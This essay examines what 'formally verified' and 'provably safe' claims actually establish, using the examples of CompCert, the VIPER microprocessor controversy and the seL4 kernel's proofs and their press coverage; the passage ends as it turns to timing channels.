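# "Formally verified" and "provably safe": what such claims establish and how they are misread

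## Verification, validation and the steps from "meets its specification" to "safe"

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a computer system does what a precise description requires. Engineers use it mainly where a failure would be serious, as in compilers, operating systems, processors and cryptographic code. Testing, which is more common, checks a program only on the inputs the tester chooses, whereas a proof covers every input. Phrases such as "formally verified" and "provably safe" have spread from research papers into sales material and the press.

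A formal proof shows only that a described system has a stated property under stated assumptions. It does not show that a product has no bugs, still less that the product is safe, although readers often take "formally verified" and "provably safe" to mean this.

### The parts of a formal proof

The computer scientist Ilya Sergey, in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Formally Verified Systems*, a set of lecture slides, takes a compiler as his example. A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, here C, into the instructions that a processor executes, here x86 assembly. A correct compiler should preserve what the program does. Written so that a proof can refer to it, the requirement is that for every valid C program P and every input,

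interpretC(P, input) = executeX86(compile(P), input)

This equation is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do. The function *compile* is the implementation, the code that runs. The other two functions are models. *interpretC* describes mathematically what C programs mean, and *executeX86* describes mathematically what the processor does. The condition that P is a valid C program is an assumption, which the proof takes as given. The proof is a sequence of statements that ends with the equation. Each statement either is an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. Proofs about real programs are too long for people to check reliably, so they are written in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq that checks every step.

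According to Sergey, once the checker has accepted the proof, a reader no longer has to trust *compile* or the person who wrote the proof, but still has to trust the two models, the assumptions and the checker. The checker has to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. Hillel Wayne, who teaches and consults on formal methods, considers an unsound checker far rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong. In *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), he also points out that most proof tools have a command that accepts a statement without proof. It lets the author fill in the details later, but an author can forget to do so.

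The trusted computing base is everything that must work for the proof to hold of the running system but that has no proof of its own: typically the compiler, the runtime software and the hardware. Its contents differ from project to project. Sergey lists three well-known ones:

- CompCert, a C compiler with 146,000 lines of specifications and proofs, relies on its description of the hardware and on an unverified parser (the component that reads the source text).
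- Verdi, with 50,000 lines, covers a protocol for keeping copies of data on several machines in agreement, and assumes among other things that memory is unlimited.
- FSCQ, with 81,000 lines, is a file system that recovers from crashes. It rests on assumptions about how the proof assistant's output becomes executable code and how that code links with other drivers.

One of Verdi's assumptions is unlimited memory, which no computer has. When an assumption is false, the proof no longer establishes its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Wayne notes that authors add some assumptions only to make the proof easier, and that the program may work well without them.

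### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation, which people conflate in everyday speech. Most textbooks repeat the version of this distinction in Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). In the wording of GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, verification addresses the question "am I building the product right?" and validation addresses "am I building the right product?"

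Standards bodies make the same distinction. Electropedia's *verification*, an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes confirmation, by objective evidence, that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". Electropedia's *validation* (2024) replaces the specified requirements with those "for a specific intended use or application", and a note adds that the confidence concerns the system's operational environment. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, quotes the 2015 edition of the systems engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 as saying "The system was built right", and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* gives the counterpart, "The right system was built." The current standard for both activities, from IEEE (2024), likewise covers both conformity to requirements and whether the system satisfies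 its intended use and user needs.

The current edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (2023) defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need" together with its constraints and conditions. Verification compares the system with that statement, while validation compares both the statement and the system built to it with the need, because the statement may misstate the need.

In these standards, "verified" does not imply mathematical proof. Electropedia counts inspections, alternative calculations and document reviews as evidence for verification. Formal verification is the kind of verification that uses proof. A proof can replace other ways of checking a program against its specification, sometimes completely, but it cannot show that the specification meets the need, because the need is not a mathematical object. Somebody has to check that by asking users, watching the system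 at work or thinking hard about the circumstances in which it will operate.

### A sorting program

A very small program shows how much depends on the specification. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and an engineer specifies that the output must be in ascending order. Formally, for any two neighbouring numbers in the output, the left one is no larger than the right one.

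A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only ascending order, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order. A proof assistant will correctly accept a proof of this, so the program is formally verified even though it is useless. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also pass.

A second condition fixes the specification by requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement on counts, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still comply. For any list of numbers, the two conditions allow exactly one output. A proof that a program always produces that output is a proof of functional correctness, which means that the program's results always match its specification.

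Such a proof is not hard to give for insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first number in a list and then inserts that number where it belongs. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. Suppose the program correctly sorts every list of some length. When it gets a list one number longer, it correctly sorts everything after the first number, then inserts that number just before the first entry that is at least as large. Everything to the left of the inserted number is smaller and everything to the right is at least as large, so the list is in order. The insertion adds one number and removes none, so the sorted list also has the same elements as the original.

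Even the repaired specification sets no limit on running time or memory, and it does not determine which of two people called Smith comes first if the customer later sorts personnel records by surname. The proof cannot establish whether these matters are unimportant to the customer or the whole reason for buying the program.

### How much "formally verified" can cover

Engineers use "formally verified" for results of very different strength. The weakest results concern properties that ordinary programming tools check automatically. Wayne's example in Computer Things is a function called *inc*, which is supposed to add one to a whole number, but whose specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number. A version that subtracts one meets that specification. Proofs that a program never crashes in certain ways, or that it is memory-safe (it never reads or writes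 memory it shouldn't), are somewhat stronger. They rule out a large and dangerous class of faults, but they do not show that any answer is right. A sorting program that always returns an empty list never crashes either. Proving full functional correctness takes much more work, and the value of the proof depends on how complete the specification is.

In cryptography, "formally verified" covers an even wider range of results. Hülsing and Oliveira (2024), in *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, written for the company SandboxAQ, describe the term as very broad and distinguish several of its meanings. One is a machine-checked argument that breaking a cryptographic design is as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem. Others are properties of the code, such as that it implements the design correctly, that it is memory-safe, and that its running time does not depend on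 secret data. A library can have any of these without the others.

Projects also differ in how much of a system they verify. The essay *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, also by Wayne, describes engineers who prove some properties of all the code, others who prove a core and check the surrounding code by conventional means, and others who prove properties of a design and then have someone write the program by hand. Wayne has seen all of these partial approaches work well in practice, but a buyer who reads only "formally verified" cannot tell which one was used.

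### Five inferences

Readers usually turn a true claim of proof into a false one by taking a small step without noticing. Five such steps account for most misreadings, and a single misreading can involve more than one.

The most obvious step is to assume that what was proved about one part holds for the whole product. Nearly every verified system has a verification boundary between the parts that have proofs and the parts that do not, and the product's name covers both. Someone takes this step if they hear that CompCert is a verified compiler and suppose that Sergey's description includes the parser.

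A second step goes *from the model to the running system*. Binary search, the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list, repeatedly looks at the middle of the remaining range. Programmers commonly found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. Wayne recalls that people had informally proved this correct for whole numbers of any size. But many programming languages store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and on a very long list the sum no longer fits. The proof was sound under its assumption of unlimited whole numbers, but it did not cover this case.

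The sorting program illustrates the inference *from the stated property to the intended one*. A less artificial example is leftpad, which adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Wayne runs a collection of verified versions, and a critic found that most if not all of them misbehave on some inputs. The proofs establish that the output has the right length as the program counts characters. Users want text that lines up on the screen, and in some scripts several stored characters combine into one visible symbol. Wayne attributes the gap to the difficulty of formalizing the intended property rather than to carelessness, since the property depends on fonts and human perception and nobody has a good way to write it as a formula. Writing a formal statement that does not express what its author meant is called misformalization, and a valid proof of such a statement does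 not establish the intended property.

People also infer that a *correct* system is *secure*. ISO/IEC/IEEE define security as "protection against intentional subversion or forced failure", which implies an opponent, who can exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Hülsing and Oliveira give the standard example. A cryptographic program may return the right result for every input but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who measures the running time can work out the key. A proof of functional correctness covers only the results, so it does not rule out this leak. A proof can cover timing too, but only if the specification and the model include it.

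The last inference is from "correct" or "secure" to "safe". The 2023 standard defines safety as the expectation that a system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Safety in this sense depends on what happens around the system, and a program can meet its specification exactly while people come to harm.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the braking logic. The ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) and the engines' thrust reversers are dangerous if they open in flight, so the software let them deploy only when sensors indicated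 that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers required enough weight on both main landing gear legs to compress the shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and came in about 20 knots fast, banking to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched the runway 770 metres from its threshold. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. For those nine seconds neither condition held, and the spoilers and reversers stayed shut although the pilots had called for reverse thrust. The crew could not override the lock-out. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds later, but a film of water reduced their grip. By then too little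 of the 2,800-metre runway remained for the aircraft to stop.

The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the sequence of events it recorded matches the logic it describes. The software met its specification, but the specification did not suit a landing on a wet runway with one wheel down. The commission mentions no formal proof of this software, so the case illustrates only a problem with specifications. A proof that the spoilers and reversers open exactly when the stated conditions hold would have been valid, but it would not have changed the landing.

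How much the specification was to blame is a separate question. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because they continued the landing in a tailwind well over the aircraft's 10-knot limit when they could still have abandoned it. It listed the aircraft's design among the factors that affected their actions. A causal analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin, hosted by the RVS research group at the University of Bielefeld, identifies fundamental factors that the commission's report mentions but does not list as causes. The manufacturer could fairly argue that a landing with 18 knots of tailwind lay outside the "defined conditions" for which anyone had called the aircraft safe. The commission nevertheless recommended that Airbus examine a way for crews to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even if the aircraft's logic had not registered a landing.

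## The VIPER microprocessor, sold as proven correct

*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, *Nature*, 1991) describes VIPER, a British chip of the 1980s, as the first microprocessor on the market whose sellers claimed a mathematical proof of its design. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory at Malvern, designed it for systems in which a computer fault could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactors. The name stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability.

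*The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987) gave RSRE's reasons for not using an existing chip. Ordinary microprocessors were so complex that probably nobody had ever fully specified one, and an exhaustive test of even the simplest would take billions of years. Many also kept running after errors such as arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large to store. VIPER was simpler, with no multiplication, floating-point arithmetic or interrupts (signals that make a processor break off what it is doing). If a sum overflowed, or the memory did not respond within 63 clock cycles, it stopped and signalled an error so that a backup could take over.

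### The claims of 1987 and 1988

Two of the designers, John Cullyer and Clive Pygott, wrote in a 1987 journal paper that they had used formal methods to "prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". In December 1987 Charter Technologies, a Worcester company licensed by the Ministry to exploit VIPER commercially, advertised the chip as having "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". The same wording appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE in September 1988. Nigel Hughes, then RSRE's director, called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design". In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988).

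Taken literally, these claims require proof connecting every level of the design, from the instruction set down to the logic gates, and the advertisement's claim requires that proof to extend to the physical chip.

### Four descriptions of one processor

NASA commissioned a review of the claims from Computational Logic, Inc., a Texas company that specialised in verification. Its reviewers read the technical documents and in April 1989 interviewed the designers and their consultants. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found four descriptions of the processor, each more detailed than the one before:

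- The top level is a single mathematical function, NEXT. It takes the contents of the memory and of the registers that a programmer can see, and returns what they will be after one instruction.
- The major-state level divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it, doing arithmetic and reading memory.
- The block level describes the main hardware units, among them the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU). RSRE wrote formulas for the units but showed the connections between them in a drawing.
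- The gate level is the circuit itself, a list of logic gates and their connections. The manufacturers wrote it in their own design languages.

Each level was supposed to implement the one above it, so NEXT served as the specification for the whole chip. But NEXT leaves out several features that made VIPER suitable for dangerous work. It does not describe what happens when an operator resets the processor, when the memory fails to reply or when an outside device forces an error, so even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered these cases.

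NEXT also defines addition only as an operation on strings of bits, without relating the strings to positive and negative numbers. Brock and Hunt point out that a programmer therefore could not have used NEXT to prove that a VIPER program adds two signed integers correctly.

### Which links had proofs

Cullyer first linked the top level to the major-state level with a proof by hand. RSRE then engaged the University of Cambridge, where Avra Cohn repeated the work in HOL, a proof assistant. It took her six months and more than a million elementary inference steps. She found errors in the major-state description that invalidated Cullyer's proof. In one, the processor decided whether a newly fetched instruction was legal by checking the previous instruction. She corrected the errors and completed the proof. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) describes it.

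This is the only finished machine-checked proof between two levels of VIPER. It covers less than it appears to because both levels represent the ALU by the same formal expression, so the proof doesn't establish what the ALU does. It shows that the phases of each instruction combine to give the right overall effect if the arithmetic is right.

Nobody proved the link from the major-state level to the block level. Cohn considered it but gave it up for technical reasons and tried to connect the block level directly to the top, so her first proof was not part of the chain. She had to start by constructing a formal description from RSRE's formulas and drawing, which took some guesswork. In her first version she swapped the names of two lines, and she noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

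Once the description was corrected, Cohn used HOL to work out what the block model does for every type of instruction. She assumed that nobody resets the machine during an instruction and that the memory always replies in time. The work stopped before she had proved that the results agree with NEXT, so *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) calls the proof partially completed. Resources had run short, HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits, and some comparisons might have needed an intimate knowledge of the design.

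Addition shows what sort of work was left. Let *r* and *m* be two 32-bit words, read as whole numbers between 0 and 2³² − 1. The block model adds them and keeps the lowest 32 bits, which gives (*r* + *m*) mod 2³². The top level first extends each word to 33 bits by copying its leftmost bit. That adds 2³² to the number if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sum is then

*r* + *m* + *k* · 2³², where *k* is 0, 1 or 2,

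and its lowest 32 bits are again (*r* + *m*) mod 2³², because multiples of 2³² do not affect them. A person can see this in a minute or two, but HOL needed every step derived from the definitions, and nobody had proved the necessary lemmas. In other cases the agreement was much less clear. Cohn gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors. She described some of the arithmetic as "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

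For the last link, from blocks to gates, RSRE relied on a kind of simulation that Pygott had devised and named "intelligent exhaustion". It simulates both the block description and the gate circuit and compares their outputs, using "unknown" as an input wherever a value cannot affect the output. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so three simulations, with inputs (0, unknown), (unknown, 0) and (1, 1), cover all four combinations. When the simulations cover every possible input, the method is as conclusive as trying each input separately.

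RSRE used more than 6,000 patterns but never proved that they covered every case. The method also works badly for arithmetic, because checking the carry from an *n*-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked the 32-bit ALU as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joins them. The simulations used ELLA, a hardware design language, while Cohn's work started from formulas that RSRE had translated from ELLA by hand, and no formal theory related those formulas to ELLA.

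Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although its makers had simulated it extensively and specified it more thoroughly than was usual. They had a stake in the matter, since Hunt had designed and verified his own processor and they compared VIPER with that processor's successor, the FM8502. The FM8502 had machine-checked proofs in a single logic from the gates up to a high-level programming language, but nobody had yet translated it into a commercial design language, which a manufacturer would need. Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, agreed with them about the missing proofs. Cullyer did too, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on to other users of HOL.

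In August 1989 RSRE repeated the gate-level check on a later version, VIPER 1A, with a better tool called NODEN. Kershaw reports that the check confirmed everything except the comparators, which had too many inputs for the tool to analyse. By then the sales claims were more than a year old, and the link between the block level and NEXT was still unproven.

### Cohn's warning about the word "proof"

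In a 1989 essay, Cohn objected to a 1988 promotional article's claim that VIPER's gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to its specification. She argued that this could be called false, because nobody had done any formal proof at or near the gate level. She thought the phrase "proof that the chip conforms" might be just an imprecise use of words. But she warned that either claim "could have catastrophic results" if people took it as an assurance that a design failure was impossible.

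In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn argues that nothing can be proved about the architects' intentions or the physical chip. People can measure and test the chip, but a proof can deal only with a model of it, and any model omits something.

Cohn thought this was more than a philosophical quibble because VIPER's models and chips had in fact differed. She found errors in the top-level and major-state descriptions, which departed from what the designers had intended, but the chips did not have these errors. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents than she had. That was lucky, but with such weak links between the models and the chips, an error could equally well have been in the chip and missing from the model.

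She accepted the word "verified" but wanted people who used it to say which level the proof reached, which behaviour it left out and what it assumed about normal operation. Without these details, readers are likely to take a claim about the model as a claim about the running system. She said she was no expert in reliability, but guessed that the correctness of an abstract design contributed fairly little to safety compared with mechanical parts, staff training and administration. She did not yet think a design verified only at that level was significantly safer than any other for controlling something very hazardous.

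### The lawsuit

RSRE received Cohn's report on the block model in May 1988, but the claims continued in the symposium form of that September and in a conference paper the next year. The abstract of that paper, *Dependable systems using `VIPER´* (Kershaw, 1989), still asserts "a complete chain of proof" between the gate-level designs and the specification. Charter said that nobody showed it Cohn's findings until mid-1989.

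The first customer to complain was Teknis, an Australian company building a railway signalling system around VIPER in an A$12 million project. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening to sue the Ministry and Charter for misrepresentation. The Ministry replied that this was a matter of "interpretation of the words used to describe" VIPER's dependability. Marconi, which was making prototype VIPER circuits, had asked the Ministry what anyone could guarantee about the chip but had not got a meeting.

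In January 1991 Charter sued the Ministry for negligently misrepresenting what the chip could do and how large its market was. Charter alleged that the design had not been proven and that the company had wasted money, staff and time as a result. Charter had made the claim of proof in its own brochure, but it said the Ministry had misled it first. The Ministry denied the allegations and lodged a defence.

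The case never reached a judgment. The Ministry required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for its legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May 1991, prepared for voluntary liquidation and dropped the action, according to an article in *The Independent* reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1991). Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed the losses on VIPER and on the Ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts.

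The minister, Kenneth Carlisle, gave the Ministry's side in Parliament on 23 May (Hansard, 1991). He acknowledged a "debate among theoreticians" over how far VIPER was "proved", but insisted that designers had verified it by the best methods available and that nobody had found an error in the design. The same could be said of many well-tested chips' freedom from known errors, but VIPER was sold as offering a stronger assurance. Carlisle also said that no safety-critical system under the Ministry's control was using VIPER.

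MacKenzie reads the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) later distinguishes between formal proof, whose authority comes from logic, and rigorous argument that mathematicians accept. A court might have had to choose between these conceptions, or it might have asked only what a buyer would reasonably understand by the word. The claim that VIPER was proven correct is hard to defend on either conception. Cohn reports that RSRE's designers themselves understood verification as complete, formal proof in an explicit logic, and they had no such proof. The chain also had gaps as a rigorous argument, since nobody had shown that the 6,000 patterns were enough or that the block model's arithmetic matched NEXT.

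### Whether proofs can vouch for machines

Computer scientists had been arguing about this for a decade before the writ. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result, because this process tends to expose mistakes. They do not come to believe it by checking a formal derivation. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so hardly anyone treats them like this, and the paper concluded that they cannot earn the same confidence.

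Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, responded in the same journal that year with an analogy from geometry. Nobody could establish Pythagoras' theorem by measuring right-angled triangles one at a time, because there are infinitely many of them. MacKenzie later used the analogy to explain why deduction can do what exhaustive testing cannot, according to the reader's notes in *Shelves of Technical Books*.

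The VIPER work suggests that machine checking makes it unnecessary for people to read the steps of a proof, but that they still need to read its statement. Cohn's block-model work ran to several million elementary steps, too many for a colleague to read. People could read Cullyer's proof, but its flaw came to light only when Cohn redid the work by machine. HOL could not have caught her interchanged line names, however, because that mistake was in the description from which the proof started. A person had to find it, and people also had to compare the sales claims with the proofs.

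The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof about an abstract machine applies to a physical one only if the physical machine's parts behave as the model describes. Only observation can support that assumption, and it can never make it certain. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what a computer will do when it runs a program.

RSRE had already conceded this for hardware. In 1987 Kershaw wrote that "proof" was not meaningful for an object that might wear out. In the same section, he said that formal techniques had validated the design. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, he credited Fetzer with the point but thought it distinguished hardware from software. Fetzer's argument applies to both, since a program does nothing until a physical machine runs it.

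Defenders of verification can accept Fetzer's premise and deny that it makes proofs pointless. A proof about a model still rules out errors in which the design, as described, departs from its specification. Kershaw's foreword explains why these errors matter for safety. Engineers protect a system against physical breakdown by running several processors together, assuming that they will fail independently. Processors that share a design fault may all fail at once, so duplication gives no protection against the faults that a proof about the design can exclude.

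VIPER is weak evidence for this benefit. The errors that Cohn's proofs exposed were in the abstract descriptions and did not appear in the chips. RSRE did find errors in the early gate-level designs that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but it found them through intelligent exhaustion, the part of the work that was not a formal proof.

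## The seL4 kernel and the word "unhackable"

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. It allocates memory and processor time and stops one program from reading or overwriting another's data, so an error in the kernel can undermine every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel includes only the functions that need full privileges, while file systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs under its control.

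seL4 is a microkernel developed by researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and the University of New South Wales. In July 2009 they finished a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Unlike VIPER's machine-checked proof, this one reached the implementation.

### What the 2009 proof established

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification gives the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the kernel) but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification, generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The C implementation is the lowest level.

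The researchers proved a property called refinement. Let R(σ, *s*) mean that the concrete state *s* represents the abstract state σ. The C code refines the specification if, whenever R(σ, *s*) holds and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, *s*′) holds. By induction on the number of steps, the code never does anything that the specification forbids. The researchers proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

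Refinement lets a specification leave choices open. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, while the C code picks by priority. The code complies because it always picks an allowed thread. Since the specification also allows other choices, the top-level theorem alone does not prove that the highest-priority thread runs first.

In the model, user programs can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and cannot be subverted by a malformed system call.

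The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and its proof took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144. These defects were in the code that would have run, unlike the errors Cohn found in VIPER's descriptions. Most were simple, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one place in the code checked for NULL instead.

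The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and it left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Klein and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept that the specification may not describe what users expect, but reply that it is easier to analyse than the C code because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long when both are written in the same notation. They add that the proof excludes whole classes of bugs.

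### Later proofs and the processors they cover

Functional correctness does not establish that the specification is secure. The team therefore proved further properties of the specification, including integrity and confidentiality, which carry over to the code through refinement. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

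A separate proof of binary correctness removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. This matters because the team compiles the kernel with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may interpret C differently from the correctness proof (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). Automatic tools compare the compiled machine code with the meaning that the correctness proof gives to the C code, so there is no need to prove that GCC is correct in general.

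Each proof applies to particular configurations, each defined by a processor architecture and a set of build options. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. A dash means neither source lists a completed proof.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
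| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | see below |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | – | – | – |

The fast path is optimised code for passing messages between programs. Hypervisor mode lets the kernel run whole guest operating systems, and the mixed-criticality version strictly limits each task's processor time. The Foundation's list omits binary correctness for ordinary 64-bit RISC-V, but *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced that the proof of it was complete.

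The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm dates only from 2026. According to the abstract of a conference talk by Barry (2026), one difficulty was that this version keeps some data for guest systems and floating-point arithmetic in physical registers. The data can stay there when the processor switches to another program, so the proof has to show that it does not leak.

All these proofs are for a single processor core. None covers start-up or the hardware that controls which memory a device may access. New features tend to arrive before their proofs because re-verification is slow. Klein and colleagues report that one early feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify.

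The security theorems also apply only if whoever builds the system sets it up correctly. The Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* gives the example that integrity cannot hold between two components that have write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the builder has placed in separate scheduling domains.

### "0 bugs", "hacker-proof" and "unhackable"

The central theorem of 2009 states that the C implementation refines the abstract specification. It does not mention bugs or attackers.

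The developers have described this result in several ways. In their 2009 conference slides, Klein and colleagues announced "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to "conditions apply". A slide in Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* (2022) crosses out the inferences from "verified" to "0 bugs" and from "I have downloaded seL4" to "I have a verified kernel". The Foundation's *What the Proof Implies*, online in 2026, answers the question of whether seL4 has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." The abstract of Heiser's 2026 article calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

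Press releases and headlines left out the conditions. *New Scientist* headlined a 2015 article "Unhackable kernel could keep all computers safe from cyberattack". In 2016 *Quanta Magazine* titled an article about verified software more generally "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed". On 8 April 2020 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, announced a foundation to support the kernel. Its press release, *seL4 developers create open source foundation*, called seL4 the first operating-system kernel that is "mathematically proved secure".

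CSIRO's phrase is the easiest of these to defend, because proofs of security properties did exist. The release would have been accurate if it had named the properties and the configurations. "Unhackable", however, means that no attacker can succeed by any route. No theorem about a kernel can establish this, because someone who steals an operator's password does not need an error in the kernel.

"Bug-free" is a claim about the code, and the defects found since 2009 give some evidence about whether it is true. *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. This is the project's own count, but its published security fixes are broadly consistent with it. The *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer error that could crash the kernel. The proof excludes this kind of error, but the error occurred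 only in an unverified multicore configuration. The *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another crash, in unverified x86 configurations, that had been present since version 4.0.0.

A fix from July 2026 is harder to classify. The *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a possible crash on 32-bit Arm. A program could request cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel would perform it without checking. The proofs assume that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly, and here it did not. When judging the proof, it is reasonable to call this a failed assumption rather than a defect in verified code, but the effect on the user is the same.

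The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. It described some of the changes as relevant to security and recommended upgrading, but a buyer who took "bug-free" literally might have ignored these updates. The defects were in code outside the proofs, so they are not a reason to dismiss the proof.

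Some people who sell verified systems think inflated claims hurt their business. In the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4, lists "a history of over-promising" among the obstacles to wider use of formal methods. He argues that the practical goal of security is to make an attack so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere.

### The helicopter exercise

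Much of the "hacker-proof" coverage drew on a demonstration by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used formal methods to protect vehicles from cyberattack. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

Kevin Hartnett's 2016 article in *Quanta Magazine* describes the exercise. At first a team of professional attackers could easily take over the helicopter's computers, because anyone who broke into one part of the software could reach all of it. Engineers then divided the mission computer's software into partitions that seL4 kept apart. In the summer of 2015 the attackers had six weeks with the rebuilt system and more access to its network than a real adversary could expect. The organisers even let them start inside a partition for non-essential functions such as the camera.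 The attackers tried but failed to break out of that partition, and they could not disrupt the helicopter's operation.

This result follows from the integrity theorem, provided that the engineers set up the partitions correctly and the hardware behaves as modeled. The proof is meant to establish that no escape exists, which six weeks of attacks by one team could not do. The attacks did give some evidence that the proof's assumptions held on a real machine.

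But the prediction concerns only what software in one partition can do to software in another. It would hold even if a helicopter's flight-control program had a fatal error in its own partition. Isolation also does not stop an enemy from jamming the radio link or sending false satellite-navigation signals, or make a compromised camera trustworthy.

Devices can also bypass the kernel. Many use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that a misbehaving DMA device could overwrite the kernel itself. The proof applies to a system with such devices only if someone has verified their drivers.

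At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited attendees to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised its seL4-based system. This is also encouraging evidence about isolation, with the same limits. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it provides no file system, networking or device drivers. Every aircraft or car that uses it therefore depends on a lot of other code.

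### Timing channels and the processor flaws of 2018

Even the confidentiality theorem does not rule out one program learning another's secrets through timing, because the proofs describe what the processor computes but not how long it takes.

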